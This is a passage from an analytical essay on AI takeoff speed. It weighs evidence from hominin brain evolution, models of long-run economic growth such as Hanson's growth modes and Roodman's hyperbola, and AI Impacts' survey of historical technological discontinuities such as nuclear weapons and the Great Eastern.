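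The formula is also relevant to E1. Seven million years is about 280,000 human generations. If each mutation with a 3 percent advantage had to wait until the previous one had finished spreading, only about 365 could have spread in that time. This limits how much new machinery evolution could build in which every part depends on an earlier one, though it doesn't limit the total number of genetic changes, because many mutations can spread at once. That is why Yudkowsky isn't surprised that human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains.

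### Other reasons for brains to grow

Yudkowsky's argument about energy has a gap, because brain size depends on the drawbacks of brain tissue as well as its benefits. Suppose that returns diminish sharply, so that every doubling of brain size *B* adds the same amount to fitness. The total benefit is then *a* ln(*B*), where *a* measures the value of thinking. Suppose also that each unit of brain reduces fitness by *c*. Selection will enlarge the brain until the benefit of one more unit, *a*/*B*, equals *c*, which gives *B* = *a*/*c*. A brain four times as large could then mean that *a* had quadrupled, that *c* had fallen by three quarters, or that *a* had doubled while *c* had halved.

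Diet could well have made larger brains easier to supply with energy. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that richer food allowed hominins to manage with a smaller gut, which freed energy for the brain, and Key notes that guts shrank around 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* similarly suggests that energy limits the number of neurons in other primates and that human ancestors overcame the limit. However, finding better food probably took some intelligence, so larger brains may themselves have helped free some of this energy.

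The psychologist Robin Dunbar linked the growth of hominin brains to life in larger social groups. If people use intelligence mainly to outwit each other, a slightly cleverer person may have many more children, even though the difference would hardly matter for building a boat. Everyone's descendants then face cleverer rivals, so the pressure continues. Sexual selection can work similarly if everyone prefers the cleverest available mate. Yudkowsky accepts that, to the extent this happened, the fossil record overstates how much the same improvement would help a machine working on a scientific problem, where being slightly better brings no outsized reward.

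In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people are powerful mainly because they inherit a large stock of cultural know-how, such as how to cook, track animals and make poisonous foods safe to eat. As this know-how grows, learning well becomes more useful, so selection favours larger brains, which can hold and extend more of it. Most species never enter this loop, because the drawbacks of a large brain outweigh its benefits until there is plenty to learn, and there is little to learn until brains are large. Henrich suggests that life on the ground got human ancestors past this obstacle by freeing their hands for tools and pushing them into larger groups for protection, where they could watch one another. He calls this part of his account speculative.

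The dates fit Henrich's account fairly well for the later period. On Gingerich's dates, brains began their second period of growth around 700,000 years ago, and tools became too complex for one individual to invent about 100,000 years later. The acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found also fits, since, as they point out, a feedback loop would produce it. But Gingerich's date could be wrong by several hundred thousand years in either direction, and a rough match in timing doesn't show whether culture enlarged brains or larger brains made culture possible. The earlier growth, from 2.0 million years ago, came long before stone tools show any clear sign of cumulative culture. Diet explains that growth better, unless knowledge about food was already accumulating without leaving evidence.

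Even with these alternatives, a weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument holds. The record refutes the claim that human intelligence required a hundredfold larger brain, or that each advance required exponentially more evolutionary time. It also suggests that the reproductive benefits of better brains continued to outweigh their drawbacks. It doesn't establish that each improvement in wiring brought a steady or rising gain in problem-solving ability, because more easily obtained food, cleverer rivals, choosy mates or growing know-how could each have enlarged brains without such a gain.

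### How a small change could have a large effect

Copying is one way in which a slight biological difference could have brought a large gain. Suppose that one person learns a skill from another, a third learns it from the second, and so on, and that each copy is correct with probability *p*. Counting the copy that finally fails, the chain has an expected length of

1 / (1 − *p*).

On average, a skill lasts for 10 copies if *p* is 90 percent, 20 if it is 95 percent, and 100 if it is 99 percent. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* bases the step from 90 to 95 percent on work by Lewis and Laland, who found that the benefits of culture rise very steeply with copying accuracy. With that small improvement in imitation, a species would have twice as long to improve a skill before losing it.

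The effect can be even sharper in a group. Suppose that everyone who has a skill tries to teach it to two others. If each pupil has a 45 percent chance of learning it, every skilled person produces 0.9 successors on average, and the skill eventually dies out. At 55 percent the average is 1.1, and the skill can spread and last indefinitely. The arithmetic is the same as in Yudkowsky's reactor, and it means that a gradual change in ability could have abrupt consequences. Nobody has measured how accurately early hominins copied each other, so the calculation shows only that such a threshold is possible.

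If something like this happened, the human gain was not in what one brain can do alone. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. Any part of the achievement that is due to numbers or writing can't also be credited to better brains. He still thinks chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. That seems likely, but it doesn't establish how much each factor contributed.

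The timeline suggests that accumulated knowledge accounts for a large share of the gain. *Homo sapiens* lived without farming for about 97 percent of its existence, and industry began about eight generations ago. Human genes have continued to change, and Yudkowsky cites a claim that the rate of change rose as much as a hundredfold after farming began. He thinks much of this change may have involved traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat. So E2 is right if it means that the biological change made an enormous gain possible, but not if it means that the gain followed quickly, since it took hundreds of thousands of years.

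### Only a species that took off can ask

The fact that evolution produced humans is weak evidence of how likely it was to do so, because everyone who studies the origin of intelligence belongs to a species in which it evolved. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will find it in their own past.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2012, and Yudkowsky illustrates their main result with lockpickers. Each has five hours to open five locks, but some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred. Almost all the lockpickers fail, and the few who succeed spend about the same time on each lock, however hard it is, because anyone who spends much longer on one runs out of time. Similarly, if intelligence required several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread fairly evenly over the history of a planet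 where it evolved.

The interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* looks much too short to contain such a step. If planets had five billion years to complete five such steps, for example, the last step would take less than 7 million years on only about 0.7 percent of the planets that completed them all. The origin of life and the evolution of complex cells are more plausible candidates. This suggests that the rise of humans from apes was not an extraordinary piece of luck whose improbability is hidden by the selection effect. It still wasn't easy, since chimpanzees and gorillas have had the same 7 million years and have not made a similar transition.

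The selection effect also has little bearing on how abrupt the human rise was. Observers must have some rise of intelligence in their past, but it could have been slow, with several species advancing side by side. The large human lead over every other living species is therefore evidence about how intelligence can develop, although it comes from a single lineage on one planet.

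## What the history of economic growth shows

People gained most of their power over the world after their brains had stopped growing, so economic history records that gain better than fossils do. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) estimates that world output, the value of everything people produce in a year, grew about 460-fold between 10,000 BC and 1820, and another hundredfold by 2019. Growth has clearly sped up, but researchers disagree about whether it did so in a few jumps or more or less continuously, and the two readings lead to different forecasts for AI.

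### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes the last two million years as three periods of steady growth, and Hanson relied on this model in his debate with Yudkowsky. Nobody measured world output until the last century or two, so most of his 54 data points come from population estimates. The economic historian Brad De Long had converted the population figures into output, which is possible because most people used to live close to subsistence. For the earliest dates, Hanson substituted newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

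In a growth mode, output doubles at a fixed interval. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows faster than the rest, so it hardly affects the total until it is large. Hanson's preferred fit has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the larger part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

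If the old mode contributes *x* and the new one *y*, Hanson sets total output at

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

When *a* is 1, the two contributions add up. For any value of *a*, the economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, with the new mode weighted by *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*). Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. Once the new mode is ten times as large as the old, its weight is therefore 99.6 percent for farming but only 55 percent for industry. On his account, the change to farming was sharp, while the change to industry is slow and was only half complete in 2020. He suggests that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry in turn improved farming.

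### From six years to two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as the earlier ones did. Farming cut the doubling time by a factor of 2^7.9, or about 239, and industry cut it by 2^7.2, or about 147. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is 329 weeks, which gives

329 / 239 = 1.4 weeks, and 329 / 147 = 2.2 weeks.

Hanson's own figures, calculated from unrounded numbers, are 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He also gets 2.1 weeks from a comparison with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared.

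An economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows almost seven-millionfold in a year. In Hanson's illustration, a new mode of growth has its first noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. On the inside view, growth stays ordinary. Roodman puts it at 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually finish catching up with rich ones.

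Hanson's forecast is much less precise than it looks. It rests on two or three past transitions, one of which compares the size of brains with the size of an economy. Hanson also fitted a model that adds four growth modes together. It places an unnamed mode that doubles every 58 years between farming and an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years. This model has as many adjustable parameters as the one behind the forecast and fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7 percent. Its last two transitions shortened the doubling time only about 15-fold and 4-fold, so the next doubling time could be from about three weeks to four years.

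Hanson's popular account, *Economics Of The Singularity* in IEEE Spectrum, predicts that economic growth will speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that the economy doubles somewhere between every week and every month instead of every 15 years. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. In a later version of the original paper, Hanson wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

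The model is a worse guide to dates. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, while the comparison with brains gives 2072. When Hanson refitted the model using only data up to 1900, it gave nearly the right doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the midpoint of the transition in 2060. It also predicted 22-fold growth for a century in which output grew 37-fold.

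### Smooth acceleration

In the rival reading, growth has sped up all along because a larger economy grows faster. The usual equation is

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If *B* is above 0, growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes only 2^(−*B*) times as long as the one before. The doublings then come so quickly that output reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and, not quite seriously, announced that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead fallen by about half since its peak in 1968.

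The mechanism can be sound even though its endpoint is absurd. When one person uses an idea, everyone else can still use it, so a single discovery can make the whole economy more productive. Roodman's example starts with one unit each of technology, labour and other inputs, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double every input. Doubling labour and other inputs would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment in the next generation is four times as large, so each input rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Output grows fourfold and then ninefold, although people invest the same share of it each time.

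In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random shocks, such as plagues, to the hyperbolic equation and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC. He estimated *B* at 0.55 and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output. He takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the economy is unstable and could grow enormously or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge.

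In the hyperbolic model, with a *B* of 0.55, each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doublings would take about 13, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1.3 years. In Hanson's model, growth instead settles towards a steady rate until a new mode arrives, and the doubling time then falls from years to weeks. Both models lead to explosive growth, but only the hyperbolic one includes several decades of visible acceleration first.

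The record doesn't clearly favour either model. Roodman fitted his model to the data before each date and compared its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and the four figures since 1990 were low. So the industrial revolution looks like a break from the earlier trend, though a smaller one than in Hanson's account. Hanson rejected the hyperbola because the best one he could fit had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004. But his own model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has about three, so his model should fit better even if the hyperbola is closer to the truth.

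### Christiano's test

Christiano defines slow takeoff as a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, which makes this disagreement testable. He expects the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Smooth hyperbolic growth easily meets this definition, because with a *B* of 0.55 each doubling takes only about one and a half times as long as the next. It would fail to meet it only if *B* were above 2.

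Hanson thinks that if the next transition is as gradual as the industrial one, output will begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable change. That would probably be too soon for a four-year doubling to finish first.

The result depends largely on how fast the new part of the economy grows. Suppose that AI-run businesses produce 1 percent of world output and double in size every year, while everything else grows by 3 percent a year. After seven years, total output is 2.5 times its starting value. It more than doubles over the last four of those years, but never grows by more than 37 percent in a single year. If the AI-run businesses double every three months instead, total output grows by 18 percent in the first year and triples in the second. Christiano thinks an automated sector that doubles every one to two years is plausible and would probably not produce a fast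 takeoff by his definition.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to the past by looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and one probable case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution was not such a case, so a repeat at much higher speed would count as a slow takeoff. This agrees with Hanson's finding that the change to farming was sharp and the change to industry gradual. Christiano also accepts that farming could have caused a discontinuity, because farming could expand the food supply much faster than foraging could.

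Output may also be the wrong measure to watch. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that people could lose control of AI before it has much effect on growth. His example is that by 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that growth was already speeding up by then. World population had grown by 0.18 percent a year in the period up to 1700, twice as fast as in the period before. That weakens the example, but hardly anyone at the time would have taken a rise of a tenth of a percentage point as a warning.

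### How much of the data is real

The early figures are bad enough to undermine much of this. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined the evidence for hyperbolic growth, especially a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates from 10,000 to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel ran a regression on the population figures up to 1700 and estimated *B* at roughly −0.2 to 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value for plain exponential growth. He concluded that growth certainly rose around the industrial revolution, but that the rise could have been a single transition caused by changes such as fossil fuels, organized research and better institutions.

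Christiano replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that a long period of constant growth is hard to reconcile with the small starting population. Suppose output grew fivefold from the year 0 to 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000-fold, over the previous 10,000 years. Starting from Roodman's figure of 4 million people living at subsistence, this would imply about 50 billion such people by the time of the Roman Empire. Growth must therefore have been slower before the year 0.

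However, Christiano conceded that the argument depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, or about 400 million people, which is far less absurd. He thought the ancient figures could easily be that far off.

Roodman tested his result by moving all the early figures up or down by their estimated uncertainty, and the median explosion date shifted only to 2043 or 2050. But he moved every figure in the same direction, and errors that differ from one century to the next could distort the shape of the curve more. The sharp transition to farming in Hanson's model and both failures of Christiano's test also rest on these poor data. The industrial transition is much better documented, and it was more gradual than the transition to farming.

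Garfinkel and Christiano ended up closer in their views than their arguments suggest. Garfinkel thought the two accounts were at least comparably plausible. Christiano considers continued acceleration the most likely single outcome, but says that history supports only a "maybe, maybe not" about a takeoff soon. He uses history mainly to argue against assuming that the future will resemble the recent past, and otherwise looks at current developments in technology.

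### The slowdown since 1970

Recent growth is the best-measured part of the record and the hardest to reconcile with either forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, output fell far behind the hyperbolic trend during the twentieth century, and growth slowed over the last fifty years of the data. Growth has also been slower than Hanson's model predicted. In that model, the economy's growth rate at the midpoint of a transition is the average of the two modes' rates, so output should have been doubling every 12.5 years by 2020, but the last doubling took 19 years. Part of the gap arises because De Long's series adjusts for better goods and Roodman's does not.

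*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) attributes the slowdown in growth to falling birth rates. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when countries became rich and families had fewer children. AI could restore it if machines can do the work of people, including research, because a richer economy can build more machines.

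This explanation fits the timing well, and it makes the slowdown weaker evidence against a future explosion. But a forecaster who accepts it expects acceleration because of a claim about the technology, that AI can replace human labour, rather than because growth has always accelerated.

### Models of AI-driven growth

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economists' work on what would happen if AI replaced human labour. They find that, across a wide range of models, growth would rise dramatically if production were completely automated, so that machines could build more machines. Based on how fast people now build factories and robots, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months.

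Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth slows as ideas get harder to find, but better technology speeds up further research, and higher output helps pay for it. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, output became infinite within six years when all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors were automated.

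That result depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025) emphasizes bottlenecks, tasks that hold up everything else. Suppose a drug project takes ten years, with five spent on analysis that AI could do instantly and five on trials in patients. AI would cut the project to five years, and making it a thousand times better at analysis would save no more time. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, but it is uncertain whether it will.

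*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth forecasts, which vary widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a scenario in which AI takes over all work within 20 years and growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year, while Daron Acemoglu expects only a modest boost. At 18 percent, the economy would grow several times faster than today's, but output would take 4.2 years to double, so neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling in Christiano's test would occur.

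So far, world output shows no sign of an AI takeoff. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) notes that AI has not yet had widespread effects on production, and output still takes about 25 years to double. To reach infinity in 2047, as in Roodman's model, output would have had to grow by about 8 percent a year from 2019, and faster after that. The slower actual growth counts against the model's dates more than against an eventual acceleration. Hanson points out that no single technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003, a period that includes the spread of computers. Even an automated sector that doubled every year would add only about one percentage point to growth in the year after it reached 1 percent of the economy.

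## How often engineered technologies have improved in jumps

World output combines the effects of thousands of technologies, so it can grow smoothly even if some of them improve in jumps. But the technology precedent is about single technologies. Its first premise (T1) is that a technology that many people are working to improve rarely jumps far above its earlier trend. The most thorough test of this premise is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020.

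### Measuring a jump in years

Researchers at AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came mostly from readers and friends, from people who answered a bounty on its website, and from an image search for graphs with sudden rises. The researchers then looked for measures they could find data on, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day. They ended with 37 or 38 trends (they report both figures) in about 21 areas, from ship size to syphilis deaths.

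The researchers measured jumps in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers assumed that the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly had another shape. They called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth more. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

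Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five that caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too sparse, noisy or irregular for this to be remarkable. These are the ten:

| Year | Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
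| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
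| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Several famous inventions caused no clear jump. Penicillin caused none in the decline of American syphilis deaths. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, which is faster growth rather than a clear jump. Grace expects the data still contain many small errors. For example, she gives the altitude record before the Paris Gun as about a mile, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) lists a balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803.

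### How common jumps are

Of the trends that AI Impacts studied, 32 percent had at least one large, robust jump. But the researchers had looked for cases that might be jumps, so they describe this figure as a loose upper bound on how often an arbitrary technology jumps, rather than an estimate. The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any year, which adds up to roughly 10 percent over a century.

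In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere (2020) sought a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without jumps in mind. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the sample. He guessed that a third of those 12, or 4 of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These are one person's quick judgements, and Sempere thinks his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. He also objected, in a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, that the 5 percent figure people kept using there was much too low.

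On this evidence, T1 is right about any given year but less reassuring about a technology's whole history. A large jump in the same few years that AI reaches human level would be a considerable coincidence, unless the two had a common cause. Sempere points out that his rates may apply only while humans do the research.

Jumps may also be followed by faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress had changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump, though she had not checked this pattern carefully. For example, the record temperature for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

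### Nuclear weapons

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of it. The best figure took about a thousand years to rise from around 0.5, for early gunpowder, to around 2. The plutonium bomb of 1945 reached about 4,500.

If the earlier trend was exponential, the rise from 0.5 to 2 was two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes another 11.1 doublings, so the jump was worth

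11.1 × 500 = about 5,600 years.

If the trend was linear, relative effectiveness had been rising by 1.5 per thousand years, or 0.0015 a year, and the jump was worth

4,498 / 0.0015 = about 3 million years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* assumes exponential growth and gives about 7,000 years. Rounding could explain the difference from 5,600. For instance, growth from 0.5 in the year 800 to 1.8 in 1942 would give almost exactly 7,000. Every estimate is enormous, so explosives clearly jumped, but the number of years means little because it can change five-hundredfold depending on the assumed curve.

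There is no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Building one more of the early plutonium bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with a share of the whole programme's costs. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. But one aircraft could now destroy a city, which mattered to governments whatever they paid per ton.

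Whether the first telegraph cable counts as a jump also depends heavily on the measure. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

### Why some technologies jumped

Nuclear weapons used a new physical effect, releasing energy from atomic nuclei that is vastly greater than the chemical energy released by earlier explosives. AI Impacts attributes the jump to this difference in energy rather than to the chain reaction. Grace (2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*) separates the two because people who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually mean the chain reaction, as Yudkowsky did with his reactor example. The record of explosives provides no evidence on whether AI has a threshold like that of a chain reaction.

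Sudden investment may also have contributed. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. But physicists only began to think such bombs plausible around 1939. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that governments spent so much because they could see a large natural jump ahead, in which case the spending was partly a result of the jump.

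The 1919 flight was different because gradual progress produced a jump once planes could fly far enough. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the best ocean liner in 1909. Planes then became much faster, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown managed it in a modified bomber, they travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

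With missiles, the physics made a jump almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can go far only by going fast. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile that starts at speed *v* and an angle of 45 degrees lands at a distance of

*v*² / *g*,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. To cover 1,600 miles, it must start at about 5,000 metres per second, which carries it forward at about 6,900 knots. The previous notable gain in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* came from an airliner that crossed at 288 knots in 1945. However smoothly rockets improved, the first one to cross the ocean was going to multiply the record. Grace thinks that someone who followed rockets separately could have predicted this. Similarly, AI systems could improve steadily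 at the parts of a researcher's job, yet have little effect on the pace of research until they were reliable enough to do all of it.

Sometimes a record jumped because nobody had previously wanted to break it. In 1918 the German army used the Paris Gun to bombard Paris from about 120 kilometres away, with shells that rose 42 kilometres, in order to frighten Parisians. The shells carried little explosive, the barrel soon wore out, and the gun could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that people could have built such a gun some time earlier but had no reason to.

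The Paris Gun fits a wider pattern. Trends in features of a product, such as its size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less clear ones, while all other trends averaged 0.7. There were no large jumps in the six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers the explanation that when people care about a measure, they search hard for improvements, and there are usually many small ones to find. Christiano gives a similar reason for expecting useful AI to improve smoothly. Six trends are too few to establish this explanation, but they support the qualification in T1 that many people must be working on the technology.

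### A jump that depends on the curve

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern* was about six times as large by volume as any other ship when it was launched in 1858. Because there was no long record of ships in general, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest British warships. By an old measure of cargo capacity, these had reached 3,759 tons in 1852, while the *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons. Compared with an exponential trend in warship size, it was 416 years early.

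Warships had been growing faster than exponentially. Their tonnage *T* roughly followed a hyperbola on which 1/*T*³ falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero in about 1869, when ships would have become infinitely large. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was 11 years ahead of this curve, which would have reached the ship's size only about a month before becoming infinite. No ship launched in 1858, however large, could have been more than 11 years ahead.

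The hyperbola fits the earlier warships better than the exponential does, but it soon failed. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and its owners never filled its cargo holds. It remained the longest ship ever built until 1899, but Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts it only about 40 years ahead of the trend in length.

Forecasters who expect AI progress to follow a hyperbola, like the one in Roodman's model of world output, will count almost any surge near the end of the curve as on trend.

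### AI Impacts on the human precedent

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that a large jump in AI is more likely than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" would suggest, though it treats the question as open. The researchers reached this view in 2018, when they had confirmed only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the full count, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common, so "extremely low" now looks too strong.

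One of the arguments they reject is the evolution precedent, which they call hominid variation. Like Christiano, they reply that evolution does not seem to have been selecting for the activities at which humans excel. It selected for doing well physically and socially in the short term, and by that standard humans may not have been unusually far ahead of earlier hominids. If so, developers who aimed directly at human-like success could probably build something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was humanlike but somewhat worse, which would be a step between chimpanzees and humans.

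The researchers also doubt that the human lead comes mainly from individual intelligence rather than from language and other ways of sharing innovations. Most of the human gain in power came late, which fits this second reply well. They would take the argument more seriously if someone showed that individual humans are radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, that evolution was at least indirectly selecting for those abilities, and that those abilities explain human success.

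A related argument is that if bigger brains made such a difference, more computing hardware could do the same for AI. AI Impacts answers that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time AI reached any given level. A jump would then require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly, for example through a new algorithm.

They also doubt that a threshold in ability would produce a jump in economic value. Suppose guns can fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and would become a hundred times more useful at 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so its buyers would not suddenly be much better off. This argument holds only if manufacturers know where the threshold is. Few physicists believed in atomic bombs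 a few years before they existed, and AI developers may not know which improvement will matter most.

### Prototypes found afterwards

One commenter on Sempere's count considers the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless for thinking about AI risk. The commenter argues that a historian with enough archives, hindsight and variables to choose from can find early versions of almost any invention and draw a smooth line through them. Even the coronavirus pandemic was continuous by that standard, since the number of cases followed a smooth curve. The commenter would rather ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it, as European ships were for the Aztecs.

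Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away like this. For example, he counted radar as a jump because it improved so fast, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. If researchers did explain away some jumps, their counts would understate the true rate.

The objection is stronger against anyone who finds smooth curves reassuring, because people can take warning from a smooth trend only if they are already watching it and know what it leads to. In 1918, a forecaster who looked up the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted that they would soon overtake ships by a wide margin, but one who studied only Atlantic crossings would have seen eighty years of slightly faster liners.

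### Fields whose main input gets cheaper

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that technology in general is a misleading comparison for AI. Engineers work out the details of a bridge themselves, whereas in machine learning people supply high-level ideas and an optimiser does most of the designing, using computing power that gets exponentially cheaper. Ngo would therefore compare AI with other fields where an important input was becoming exponentially cheaper, such as those that rely on DNA sequencing.

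Cheaper computing could make progress either smoother or more abrupt. Suppose that an insight saves 100 units of computing power. It doubles what a developer with 100 units can do, but adds only 0.01% to what a developer with a million units can do. In this case computing power and insight are substitutes, and steady growth in computing power smooths out the irregular arrival of insights.

Now suppose that performance is the square root of computing power, and that an insight raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6. If developers have 100 units of computing power when they discover it, performance rises from 10 to about 16. If they have a million units, performance rises from 1,000 to about 4,000. Insights and computing power are complements in this case, so a late discovery causes a larger jump than an early one. Ngo guesses, with little confidence, that the two used to be substitutes, when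 researchers built a lot of knowledge about each task into their programs, and are becoming complements as researchers turn to general methods.

AI Impacts did study one trend of roughly the kind Ngo asks for. Chess programs ran on ever cheaper computers, and between 1984 and 2018 their ratings never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. But for most of that time their programmers relied heavily on knowledge of chess, so Ngo would expect smooth progress there too. A better test would need several fields that depended on an input that was rapidly getting cheaper and on general methods for using it, and bridges, guns and steamships can't substitute for those fields.

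## How slowly past technologies spread, and whether AI is spreading the same way

A technology can improve suddenly and still take decades to change the economy, because people have to build products with it, learn to use them and reorganize their work. This delay is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the best-known recent case for treating AI like earlier technologies. In it, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan say they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

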